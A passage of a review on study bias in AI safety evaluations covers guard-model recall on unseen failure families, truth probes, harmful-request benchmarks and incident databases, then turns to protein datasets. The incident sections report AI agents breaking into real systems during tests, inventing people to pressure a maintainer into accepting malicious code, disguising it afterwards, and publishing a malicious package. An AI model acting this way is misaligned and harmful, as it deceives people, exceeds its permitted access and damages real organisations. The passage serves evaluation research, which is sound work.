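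The table shows recall when the guard model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The second column shows recall when two detectors of unusual inputs are added. The third shows recall for guard models whose training data also included the six other families.

| Failures | Guard model | With detectors of unusual inputs | Trained on six other families |
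|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | – |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Lies about failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Average of the seven unseen families | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

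Feng and colleagues report that the added detectors raise average recall from about 39% to 45%. Those averages include the known failures as an eighth test set, so the last row of the table gives the averages for the seven unseen families alone, which are lower.

Even the 31% is very uncertain as a forecast. The test has over 10,000 harmful conversations, but they come from only seven families, and recall ranges from 0% to 83% across them. If the seven were a random sample of future families, the 95% interval for the average would be roughly 2% to 61%. They aren't, because researchers chose failures they already knew about. The family about controlling the user, for example, was inspired by a widely reported 2023 incident with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The figures also don't apply directly to commercial guard models, which have seen many more kinds of failure.

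#### Detecting unusual inputs

The two added detectors estimate how different a conversation is from the safe conversations in the training data. One uses perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on those conversations finds the text hard to predict. The other uses the guard model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. If safe conversations have mean activations μ and covariance matrix Σ, a conversation with activations *z* lies at a Mahalanobis distance of

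*d* = √((*z* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − μ)).

The combined system adds the guard model's score to a weighted score for unusualness. Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight that did not reduce recall on known failures, so they did not use the unseen families to set it.

Adding the detectors helped more than making the model bigger. In another series of models, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors reached 29.9% on the seven unseen families, while a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them reached 28.5%. Combining five guard models did not help, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

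The detectors can cause false alarms on harmless conversations of an unfamiliar kind. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was almost absent from the training data. The plain guard model flagged none of them, while the version with both detectors flagged 97.8%. With the Mahalanobis detector alone, the rate was 98.4%, and it fell to 7.6% after the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to that detector's training data. A developer who knows about the problem can fix it easily, but speakers of a language the developer did not think of would still have nearly all their conversations flagged. The developer should therefore hold out families of harmless cases as well as harmful ones.

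A simpler alternative is to accept more false alarms from the guard model alone. Letting it flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1% raises its recall from 38.8% to 44.1% by the paper's average, which includes the known failures. This increase is most of what adding the detectors achieves.

#### More kinds of training data

Training on the six other families raised average recall on the seventh to 51.8%, but some of this gain came from similarities between families. Training on just one of the two families about tools raised recall on lies about failed tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, close to the 30.7% from training on all six.

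To separate the effect of resemblance from a general benefit of variety, Feng and colleagues also trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one other family. They counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. Together, the six models caught an average of 47.0% of failures, compared with 51.8% for the single model trained on everything. Variety helped greatly with scheming and hidden tool use, and little or not at all elsewhere. The comparison may understate the benefit of variety, because six models that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%.

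### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's activations as input instead of its text. Researchers train probes on statements known to be true or false to try to detect when a model outputs a statement it represents internally as false. Many of the training statements are simple and well known, such as statements about which cities are capitals.

Early results were encouraging. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that in larger models, probes trained on comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations. Training on both statements and their opposites made the probes generalize better.

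A probe trained on simple statements can fail when those statements are negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on the simplest factual statements and tested them on negated versions. Probes on the model's fourth layer did almost perfectly on the original statements. But on negated statements, probes on the fourth to tenth layers had an AUROC close to 0, so they consistently classified true statements as false and vice versa. Probes on the middle layers worked well on both. A developer who tested only the original statements would have no reason to prefer the middle layers.

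Probes do worse when the kind of task or falsehood changes. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions, failed on eight other datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations, and that a probe worked on another task only when the two tasks' directions were similar.

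*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more detailed results for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five original types, well below chance. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. The model's activations therefore contained a signal that worked for every type, but the probes trained on narrower sets had learned different signals.

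That success does not show that the combined probe would work on a new kind of lie, since every kind in the test was also in the training data. Holding out one kind at a time would test this, as with the families in MOOD.

*Rift* (2026) comes closest to an opposing result. It collected honest and false answers to 12 facts each in geography, science and history, trained a probe on one subject and tested it on the others. Transfer was almost perfect, but the answers in all three subjects followed the same template, which the paper acknowledges the probe may have learned. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which evaluated eight earlier probes, notes that one trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly on text in chat format. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites narrow training data and the choice of contrasting prompts as reasons for failure.

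These studies change the kind of falsehood or the format, but they don't compare famous facts with obscure ones. A probe trained on capital cities might still work on little-known towns if the model has learned the facts about them. If it hasn't, its activations may contain nothing for the probe to detect. A tester should first check which questions about obscure facts the model can answer, and report the probe's results on the rest separately.

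### Separating study bias from other causes

Poor recall on a held-out family shows that the detector depends on having seen that family. A well-studied family could also have poor recall if it were left out of training, so this result alone doesn't show that research attention is to blame. To measure the effect of attention, a developer can hold out both well-known and little-known families from the same period and compare recall on them.

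In the following invented example, recall on known families is 95%:

| Held-out families | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 60% | 50% |
| Little known | 45% | 35% |

Here 35 points of the drop occur even for older, well-known families, because the detector has never seen them. Being newer adds another 10 points to the drop, and being little known adds another 15. Only those 15 points are evidence that a detector built from well-known cases does worse on obscure ones. Attention could be measured by the number of public datasets that include a generator, or by the number of catalogued flaws in a software project.

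The comparison works only if the groups are alike in other ways. The developer must remove near copies before forming the families, and someone should recheck a random sample of labels in every group, since labels may be worse for obscure cases. Incidental differences between positives and negatives also matter. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* notes that differences in compression and resolution distort results on GenImage, a benchmark with millions of images, by giving detectors a shortcut. If such differences are stronger for some generators than for others, they could be mistaken for an effect of attention. Processing all images, real and fake, the same way before training and testing would remove much of that difference.

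## Testing AI safety with familiar requests and reported incidents

Much of the public evidence about the safety of language models comes from tests that count how many harmful requests a model fulfils, and from databases of incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Both favour harms that people have already noticed, just as guard models mostly catch the kinds of failure found in their training data.

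### Which harms the request sets cover

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared ten published sets of harmful requests. They merged the sets' categories into a finer list of 44 and had GPT-4 sort all 3,656 requests into it. Hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily over-represented compared with an even spread of about 83 requests per category. Requests about self-harm were roughly a third as common as requests about fraud, and violations of personal data and crimes against animals were also scarce.

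The true gaps may be larger. When a request fitted none of the categories, four of the researchers read it and decided whether to add a new one. The 44 categories therefore cover harms that earlier builders had thought of. A harm missing from all ten sets would probably have no category, so the comparison could not reveal the gap.

The way people compile these sets helps explain why the same harms recur. Xie and colleagues list the sources of 17 earlier benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks include text written by language models, and six include items from existing datasets. For example, an unrestricted version of the open model Vicuna generated the 500 harmful instructions in AdvBench. A model asked to write harmful requests will probably produce the kinds most common in its training text, and builders who reuse older sets pass those examples on.

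AdvBench's requests also vary little in form. All of them are commands, although earlier work had found that models may respond differently when the same request is phrased as a question. Xie and colleagues therefore rewrote each of their own requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, other languages and simple ciphers.

Their own set has 440 requests, ten in each of the 44 categories. After they removed poor and duplicate items from the earlier sets, many categories had fewer than ten left, so they wrote new requests. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to earlier items.

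The mix of harms in a test set matters because models treat the categories differently. Nearly all the models that Xie and colleagues tested refused most requests for help with harassment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. Two sets can also rank models in opposite orders. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 10.7% of the requests in *SORRY-Bench*, compared with 25.0% for the GPT-4 preview of the same month. On HarmBench, the published figures are 33.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9.3% for the GPT-4 preview. Xie and colleagues warn against comparing such scores directly because the benchmarks also differ in their settings and scoring rules. The reversal can't be attributed to the choice of harms alone, but it shows that a single "safety score" means little without a description of the test set.

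An equal number of requests per category may not be the right mix either, since people make some kinds of harmful request more often than others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, combined models' refusal rates on one benchmark with how often each topic appears in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The table gives their figures for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The last column is the topic's frequency multiplied by the share of requests the model did not refuse.

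| Topic | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 50.0% | 5.93% | 29.7 |
| Violence and extremism | 48.9% | 0.79% | 4.0 |
| Hate and toxicity | 68.2% | 0.14% | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 81.1% | 0.05% | 0.09 |

The model refused about half of the requests in each of the first two categories, but the expected number of failures differs more than sevenfold between them. These estimates are rough because WildChat is not a representative sample of use, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and because the calculation assumes that real queries are as hard to refuse as those in the benchmark.

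By this measure, self-harm is the rarest of the four topics. A 440-item set that matched the real frequencies of these topics would contain about three requests about self-harm, far too few to measure how the model handles them. Yet a single failure on such a request may lead to a death. A tester therefore needs enough items in every serious category, and can account for frequency and severity when combining the results.

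### Known and unknown risks

Yu and colleagues calculated those rates as an illustration in a larger review, which first appeared in January 2026 and covers 210 safety benchmarks. They searched the main machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences and a preprint library for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They kept English-language papers that introduced a relevant benchmark and coded them in batches. After 160 benchmarks, they found no new patterns, and they continued to 210 to confirm this.

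That method is reasonable for finding the main types of benchmark but weaker for estimating how common each type is. Yu and colleagues say their exact counts are only indicative. The sampling frame also leaves out tests that companies run but never publish.

They sorted the benchmarks by whether safety testers are aware of a risk and whether anybody understands it:

| | Risk understood | Risk not yet understood |
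|---|---|---|
| **Testers aware of it** | 170 | 33 |
| **Testers not aware of it** | 5 | 2 |

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test documented failures with methods chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 look for new forms of an expected failure. GPTFuzz, for instance, searches automatically for new jailbreak prompts. Five cover problems that researchers in other fields understand well but safety testers tend to overlook. One of them, CARNOVEL, treats a driving system's poor performance in unfamiliar conditions as a safety problem. The last two found behaviour that nobody had predicted. One of these, LLMArena, has several language models interact, which can reveal behaviour, such as herding, that does not occur when a model works alone.

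The near-empty last cell is less alarming than it looks, because a conventional benchmark can hardly belong there. Once somebody writes a test for a risk, testers know about it. Exploratory work, in which people probe a model without a fixed list, often produces a report on one model rather than a reusable benchmark. Other counts in the review are more direct evidence of narrowness. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use fixed data and 143 test only single exchanges, although many people have long conversations with AI systems or let them act through tools.

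Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, several of which concern finding new failures. They say builders should state which risks a benchmark leaves out. By their count, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks do this explicitly. They also recommend more open-ended methods, including programs that keep altering a starting prompt, tests written by language models, and simulations with many agents. They propose portals where anyone can submit a failure and receive credit after others have checked it. They also suggest sampling real conversations and grouping them by how the model responds instead of by topic. This can reveal harmless-looking requests that lead to harmful answers, which a list of forbidden topics would miss.

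Some of these methods inherit the bias they are meant to reduce. A program that alters known jailbreaks will mostly find similar ones. Yu and colleagues also mention benchmarks that builders update with material from news and forums. This helps with new events but still favours the ones that drew attention. Real conversations depend less on what testers or journalists find interesting, but they can reveal only harms that show up in the text, and privacy rules limit access to them.

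Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark that starts from a target population instead of from earlier tests. It covers American teenagers who talk to chatbots about mental health, and takes the frequency of each problem from a national survey. Some prompts state the problem directly, while others hint at it, present it as fiction or reveal it over several turns. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. They estimated 46,200 such conversations a month for ChatGPT and 2,300 for Claude, a difference that arises because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These estimates depend on several assumptions about usage. A language model graded the answers and agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 checked items.

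### Whether models have already seen the tests

Many harmful-request sets are public, and later sets repeat some of their items, so they could easily end up in a new model's training text. OpenAI's audit found that this had happened with coding benchmarks, but there is much less evidence for safety tests. Xie and colleagues say that a future developer might accidentally train on their data, but that they don't know whether contamination will become as serious for safety tests as for capability tests. Yu and colleagues also warn that models may have seen test items.

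Seeing test items during training would affect safety scores differently from coding scores. A model can memorise the solution to a coding problem, but a harmful request on its own does not indicate that the model should refuse, so reading it need not improve the score. The score would rise if the developer trained the model to refuse the published requests, or if the training text included them alongside examples of refusals. The model might then refuse the familiar wording but still help when the same request is worded differently.

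A tester can look for this as with other test items, by comparing a model's responses to original and altered requests from both well-known and little-known sets. Altered versions of harmful requests must be as blatantly harmful as the originals, and people can check this by rating both without knowing which is which.

Xie and colleagues restrict access to their data, mainly to prevent misuse, and suggest keeping part of a future version private. Private items would make memorised refusals less useful. But if those items came from the same 44 categories, they still would not measure how a model handles other harms.

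### From an event to a database entry

Incident databases record real events, so they can include harms that no test designer thought of. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) count both events that caused harm and near misses as incidents, though they note that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025. An incident enters a database only if somebody discovers it, connects it to an AI system and reports it, and the database's editors accept it.

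Incidents can go undiscovered for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic discovered this in July 2026, but the earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

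Sometimes nobody can see both the cause and the harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what the person did next, while the victim of a fraud may not know that an AI system wrote the message. Slow harms spread over many people may never produce a single event that someone would report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for serious mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. Such conditions are hard to record in a database of separate events, and the estimate does not show how many of those people the chatbot made worse.

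People who discover an incident may have no duty to report it. Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI. Gomez and colleagues criticise the thresholds in some of these laws. They read California's law as treating the theft of a model's parameters as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Another threshold requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, so a breach that caused documented psychological harm to some of 10,000 users could fall below it.

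Voluntary reporting can miss incidents because companies may keep quiet if a report could lead to a fine, and not every developer gives users a way to report harm. Aviation avoids part of this problem by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system. Reports of pesticide harm come through many channels, including farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need several channels too, because information about its harms is similarly scattered.

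Most public AI incident databases depend on volunteers. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions from the public and filters them. Its founder, Sean McGregor, defined incidents broadly enough to include alleged harms, so an entry may describe an unconfirmed event. Most of the top contributors on the database's own list come from civil society, and Wei and Heim say that such databases lack industry support and often lack the details needed to prevent a repeat. In a 2024 analysis of the database, which Gomez and colleagues cite, Paeth and others describe harms that accumulate from many small events as a persistent difficulty. For example, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, which an editor could enter as one incident or as thousands.

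Even discrete events are hard to count. Anthropic's three incidents took place in six test runs, four of them against the same organisation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that covers all three in a single entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But the monitor has two entries, both with software-generated summaries, for what appears to be one breach by a Meta model. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the event as harm to property. Counting entries would give one incident for Anthropic and two for Meta.

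Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve an international response. They applied the criteria to ten incidents, escalating five, issuing a lower-level alert for two and discarding three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The results show how such criteria can exclude serious incidents that have already been recorded. Because all ten incidents were already documented, the test can't show what undiscovered ones look like.

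### When publicity leads to more reports

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. Reports of a side effect tend to increase after a warning or news story about it, even if the drug causes it no more often than before. Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 cases of a rash each month, and doctors report 2% of them, or 20. If a news story raises the reporting rate to 8%, the regulator receives 80 reports a month, even though the drug still causes 1,000 cases.

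On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic says this disclosure prompted it to search its own records. It began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three of its incidents by the next day. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's incidents might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

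The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead made its discovery through security monitoring, which on 28 July detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how staff traced this to AI agents that were acting against real people and organisations. The agents had started on 25 July, so AISI could not have found this activity in old records. It has since begun to audit its past tests, and any incidents it finds there will come from searching.

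It is less clear what led to the discovery of the Meta and Google breaches. According to Fortune (2026), the news site The Information first reported the Meta breach in August, and Meta then confirmed it. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, which Google confirmed only after the other companies' disclosures. We would expect this order of events if the first disclosure had prompted other companies to search for breaches, but a journalist's source or a routine audit could also have produced it.

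A chart of these breaches by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise from July onward, even though some of them occurred in April and May. Anyone who uses incident data to measure a trend should therefore record both dates and, if possible, how each incident was discovered.

The cases also share a cause. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached outside organisations during tests with the same company, Irregular. Willison reports that Google's test also involved Irregular. Anthropic attributes its incidents to a misunderstanding that left the test machines connected to the internet. Several breaches with one tester provide less independent evidence than the same number with different testers, just as several variants in one gene provide less than variants in different genes.

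### Estimating how many incidents are missing

If two databases collect incidents separately, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 24 appear on both. The first list then contains 24/80 = 30% of the second. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should also contain about 30% of the total, which gives

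120 / 0.30 = 120 × 80 / 24 = 400.

The two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents, so about 224 would be missing from both. Accounting for chance alone, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 300 to 540.

The larger problem is the assumption that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Famous incidents tend to reach both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The following invented population produces exactly the same two lists:

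| Incidents | True number | First list | Second list | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Obscure | 600 | 90 | 60 | 9 |
| All | 640 | 120 | 80 | 24 |

The true total is 640, not 400. The 40 famous incidents are 6% of the population but account for 15 of the 24 matches. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, because 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 and 90 × 60 / 9 = 600. An analyst could try this with real databases by grouping incidents by the number of news articles about each one. The estimate of 600 obscure incidents is imprecise because it depends on only nine matches, and its 95% interval runs from about 340 to 1,060.

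Other errors can raise the estimate. If the analyst failed to recognise 6 of the 24 shared incidents because the lists described them differently, the estimate would rise from 400 to 533. The OECD's two descriptions of the Meta breach show how easily this could happen. An editor who skips incidents that another database already covers would also reduce the overlap. For AI incidents, though, shared news coverage probably has a stronger effect than either of these errors, so 400 is more likely to be too low than too high. No version of the method can count incidents that have no chance of reaching either list, such as a breach that nobody notices.

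### Tests with a known number of trials

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because it leaves out the times when nothing went wrong. A designed test records those too. The institute ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models and found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 runs (8%). The table shows the runs by model. The institute attributes two of the 19 unsanctioned actions to one run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Mythos 5, so the other nine runs were of Mythos 5.

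| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–14% |

The 8% is an average over this mix of models, so it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The intervals are also too narrow because they were calculated as if the runs were independent. But one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions arose from a single sustained line of activity.

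The rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. AISI has not yet established when the agents understood that they were acting on real targets, and it reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

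Anthropic's review also reports the total number of runs, with six breaches in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The institute's rate of about 1 in 12 is nearly 2,000 times as high, but its agents were not necessarily that much more dangerous. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, whereas the institute counted any harmful action beyond the task, including failed attempts. Anthropic's total covers every reviewed run in which a model could have obtained internet access, while the institute's covers one difficult exercise in which internet access was deliberately left open. Each rate applies only to the kinds of run it covers, so a safety claim that quotes a rate should also describe those runs.

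### What an incident can show

Despite these weaknesses, a single well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible. The institute had not expected its agents to deceive strangers on the internet, and they had no instructions to do so. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code.

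Such a record also shows how a failure unfolds, which a pass rate does not. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. This required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model tried and failed to get money for a number, then found an email service that did not require one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. Early on, the model's written reasoning stated that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then argued its way to the conclusion that everything was simulated. A developer can see from this sequence where a safeguard could have stopped the attack, for instance when the model first tried to open an outside account.

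Incidents are much weaker evidence about which models are safer. In Anthropic's three cases, the oldest model kept attacking after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with improvement but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models faced different tasks and saw different signs that their targets were real.

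A tester can get that comparison by turning the incident into an experiment. Every model would face the same tasks inside a sealed copy of the internet, and the tester would vary whether the task is solvable, whether the prompt forbids contact with outsiders, and how obvious it is that a target is not part of the exercise. The institute's records suggest that solvability matters but does not fully explain the behavior, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task. The scenarios should also go beyond GitHub and PyPI. Otherwise, the test would mainly measure whether models avoid repeating the publicized incidents.

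## Correcting the sample and reporting what remains

Dataset builders do not always need to remove study bias when they find it. Well-studied cases usually have more reliable labels, because more people have had reason to check them. *Interpreting protein variant effects with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning* (Livesey and Marsh, 2022) describes an experiment that measured the effects of nearly 4,000 BRCA1 variants in human cells. The results agreed closely with the classifications in ClinVar. The researchers could make this comparison only because doctors had already classified many BRCA1 variants. For a gene with no classified variants, they could not have told whether the measurements reflected disease.

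A few famous cases make a good first test. If a new method fails on BRCA1, the developer has little reason to expect better results on a gene with fewer and worse labels. Success on BRCA1 is much weaker evidence about how the method will do on other genes, because it could depend on how well BRCA1 has been studied.

Familiar cases also allow comparison with earlier work. According to Livesey and Marsh, developers had compared almost every variant predictor from the previous ten years with SIFT and PolyPhen-2, two of the oldest tools. Replacing a standard test set loses such comparisons, so it is usually better to keep the old set and report results on both.

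Some heavily studied examples also deserve the attention they get. Mistry, Kloppmann and colleagues (2013), in *An estimated 5% of new protein structures solved today*, counted 510 structures released in 2012 that contained a protein kinase domain. They point out that some proteins take several shapes or bind many partners, so another structure of a known protein can still be informative. A dataset full of kinases is appropriate for a company that designs drugs against them, because kinases are its target population, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about all proteins.

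### Weighting the examples

The cheapest remedy keeps the dataset as it is and gives under-represented cases more weight. In inverse-probability weighting, a case *i* that had a probability *π*<sub>i</sub> of entering the dataset gets the weight *w*<sub>i</sub> = 1/*π*<sub>i</sub>. The corrected accuracy is

Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>,

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model is right on case *i* and 0 if it is wrong.

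Suppose the target population has 20,000 genes, of which 2,000 are famous, and a benchmark of 1,000 genes contains 800 famous and 200 obscure ones. The probability that a famous gene was included is 800/2,000 = 0.4, so its weight is 1/0.4 = 2.5. For an obscure gene, the probability is 200/18,000 and the weight is 90. Only the ratio matters, so the developer can divide both weights by 20 to get 0.125 and 4.5, which average 1 over the benchmark. With these weights, the invented model's benchmark score falls from 90% to 72.5%, its true score on the population.

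The correction makes the score less precise, because it now depends mostly on 200 genes. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = (Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.125² + 200 × 4.5²) ≈ 246.

The 95% margin of error around the 72.5% is about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a random sample of 1,000 genes.

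Weighting assumes that the obscure genes in the benchmark resemble those outside it. This is doubtful if laboratories tested the 200 because they looked promising, and each of them now represents 90 genes. Dividing the genes into finer groups makes the assumption more plausible but can produce extreme weights. If the least-studied 40% of the population had only five genes in the benchmark, each would need a weight of 80, and the effective sample size would fall to about 30. Capping the weights makes the score more stable but leaves some of the bias.

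Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of case that is absent from the sample. A benchmark without membrane proteins provides no information about how the model handles them, so the developer can only exclude them from claims about the model's performance.

Developers can also use weights in training, multiplying each example's loss by its weight. The benefit is less certain in training, since weighting every software project equally made Chen and colleagues' flaw detectors worse on unseen projects. Weighting also corrects only for which cases were chosen. If many obscure positives are unlabelled, the developer still needs positive-unlabelled learning or new tests.

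### Collecting new cases

New labels help most where the dataset has few. In the weighted example, labelling another 200 famous genes would leave the margin of error at about 5.7 points. Labelling 200 obscure genes, drawn at random from the full list, would reduce it to about 4.0.

A stratified sample takes a fixed number of cases from each level of attention. With 100 genes from each decile, the builder could report an accuracy for every decile, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points where accuracy is 70%. The average of the ten accuracies then gives the score for the whole population. This assumes that the laboratory can test every gene in the sample, so the builder should again record any genes that drop out instead of quietly replacing them with easier ones.

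This kind of collection is expensive and brings researchers little credit. In *Benchmarking and Evaluation of AI Models in Biology*, Fahsbender, Andersson and colleagues (2025) report that participants in a workshop held by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a funder of biomedical research, recommended investing in datasets designed for benchmarking, some of which could be reserved for testing. Schwartz and colleagues warn that adding a few more datasets cannot fix uneven research attention.

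Recent experiments suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Adding more structures of the usual kind improved Boltz-2 little, while more varied training data helped both guard models and software flaw detectors handle unfamiliar cases. Those cases were not necessarily little-studied, so the results only indirectly support collecting a broader range of data.

#### Measuring every change in a protein

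Deep mutational scanning tests variants within a protein without researchers choosing which ones to study. Researchers make a library of altered copies of the gene, ideally including every possible replacement at every position. They put the copies into cells whose growth depends on the protein, then sequence the DNA at several times. Variants that damage the protein become rarer, and researchers score each variant by how its frequency changes.

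The resulting labels don't depend on earlier classifications, so they avoid the usual circularity. But researchers still choose which proteins to study, and the main clinical examples Livesey and Marsh give are BRCA1 and PTEN, both famous cancer genes. They also warn that when cells don't naturally need a protein, researchers have to link its function to growth artificially, and the resulting scores may not correspond to disease risk.

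Beltran, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method on a much larger scale in *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains*. A domain is a part of a protein that folds independently. They attached each domain to a fragment of an essential enzyme, so cells grew faster if they contained more of the domain. The growth rate therefore measures how a variant affects the domain's abundance, which largely reflects its stability.

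The final dataset has 563,534 variants in 522 domains, nearly five times as many stability measurements of human variants as before, but it still covers only 2.1% of human proteins. The original library had 1,248 domains, so more than half are missing from the final dataset. A systematic experiment can introduce its own selection bias, so a builder who uses such data should check whether the missing domains have something in common.

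Only 943 of the dataset's variants, about one in 600, are clinically classified as harmful or harmless, and a quarter of the domains contain three quarters of the harmful variants. The stability scores can't simply replace these labels, because about 61% of the harmful variants and 40% of the harmless ones detectably destabilised their domain. Many mutations that cause Rett syndrome, a severe developmental disorder, leave the protein stable and probably stop it from binding DNA. The scores were therefore worse than general-purpose predictors at classifying clinical variants.

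There is some evidence that models trained on systematic measurements work on unfamiliar proteins. Beltran and colleagues tested ThermoMPNN, a stability predictor trained on data from an earlier large experiment. Its median rank correlation with the new measurements was 0.57, excluding zinc fingers, which are small domains that need a metal to hold their shape. The median was also 0.57 on domains unrelated to any in its training data.

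This result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover all neglected proteins. The earlier experiment, *Mega-scale experimental analysis of protein folding stability in biology and design*, took its natural proteins from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, and used nearly all the suitable small domains there. Proteins without a known structure therefore could not be selected. All the stability predictors that Beltran and colleagues tested also did poorly on zinc fingers, which make up 148 of the 522 domains.

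The next user of a systematic dataset can narrow it again. *VEFill*, a model that fills in missing mutation scores, uses the new stability data. Its versions with the most input features were trained on 140 domains, while a version with fewer features could use 521. Keeping only the versions with the most features would limit training to about a quarter of the variants.

### The Protein Structure Initiative

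The largest attempt to correct a biased scientific sample was probably the Protein Structure Initiative, which the US National Institutes of Health funded from 2000 to 2015. It paid centres to look for new kinds of protein when most newly determined structures closely resembled earlier ones.

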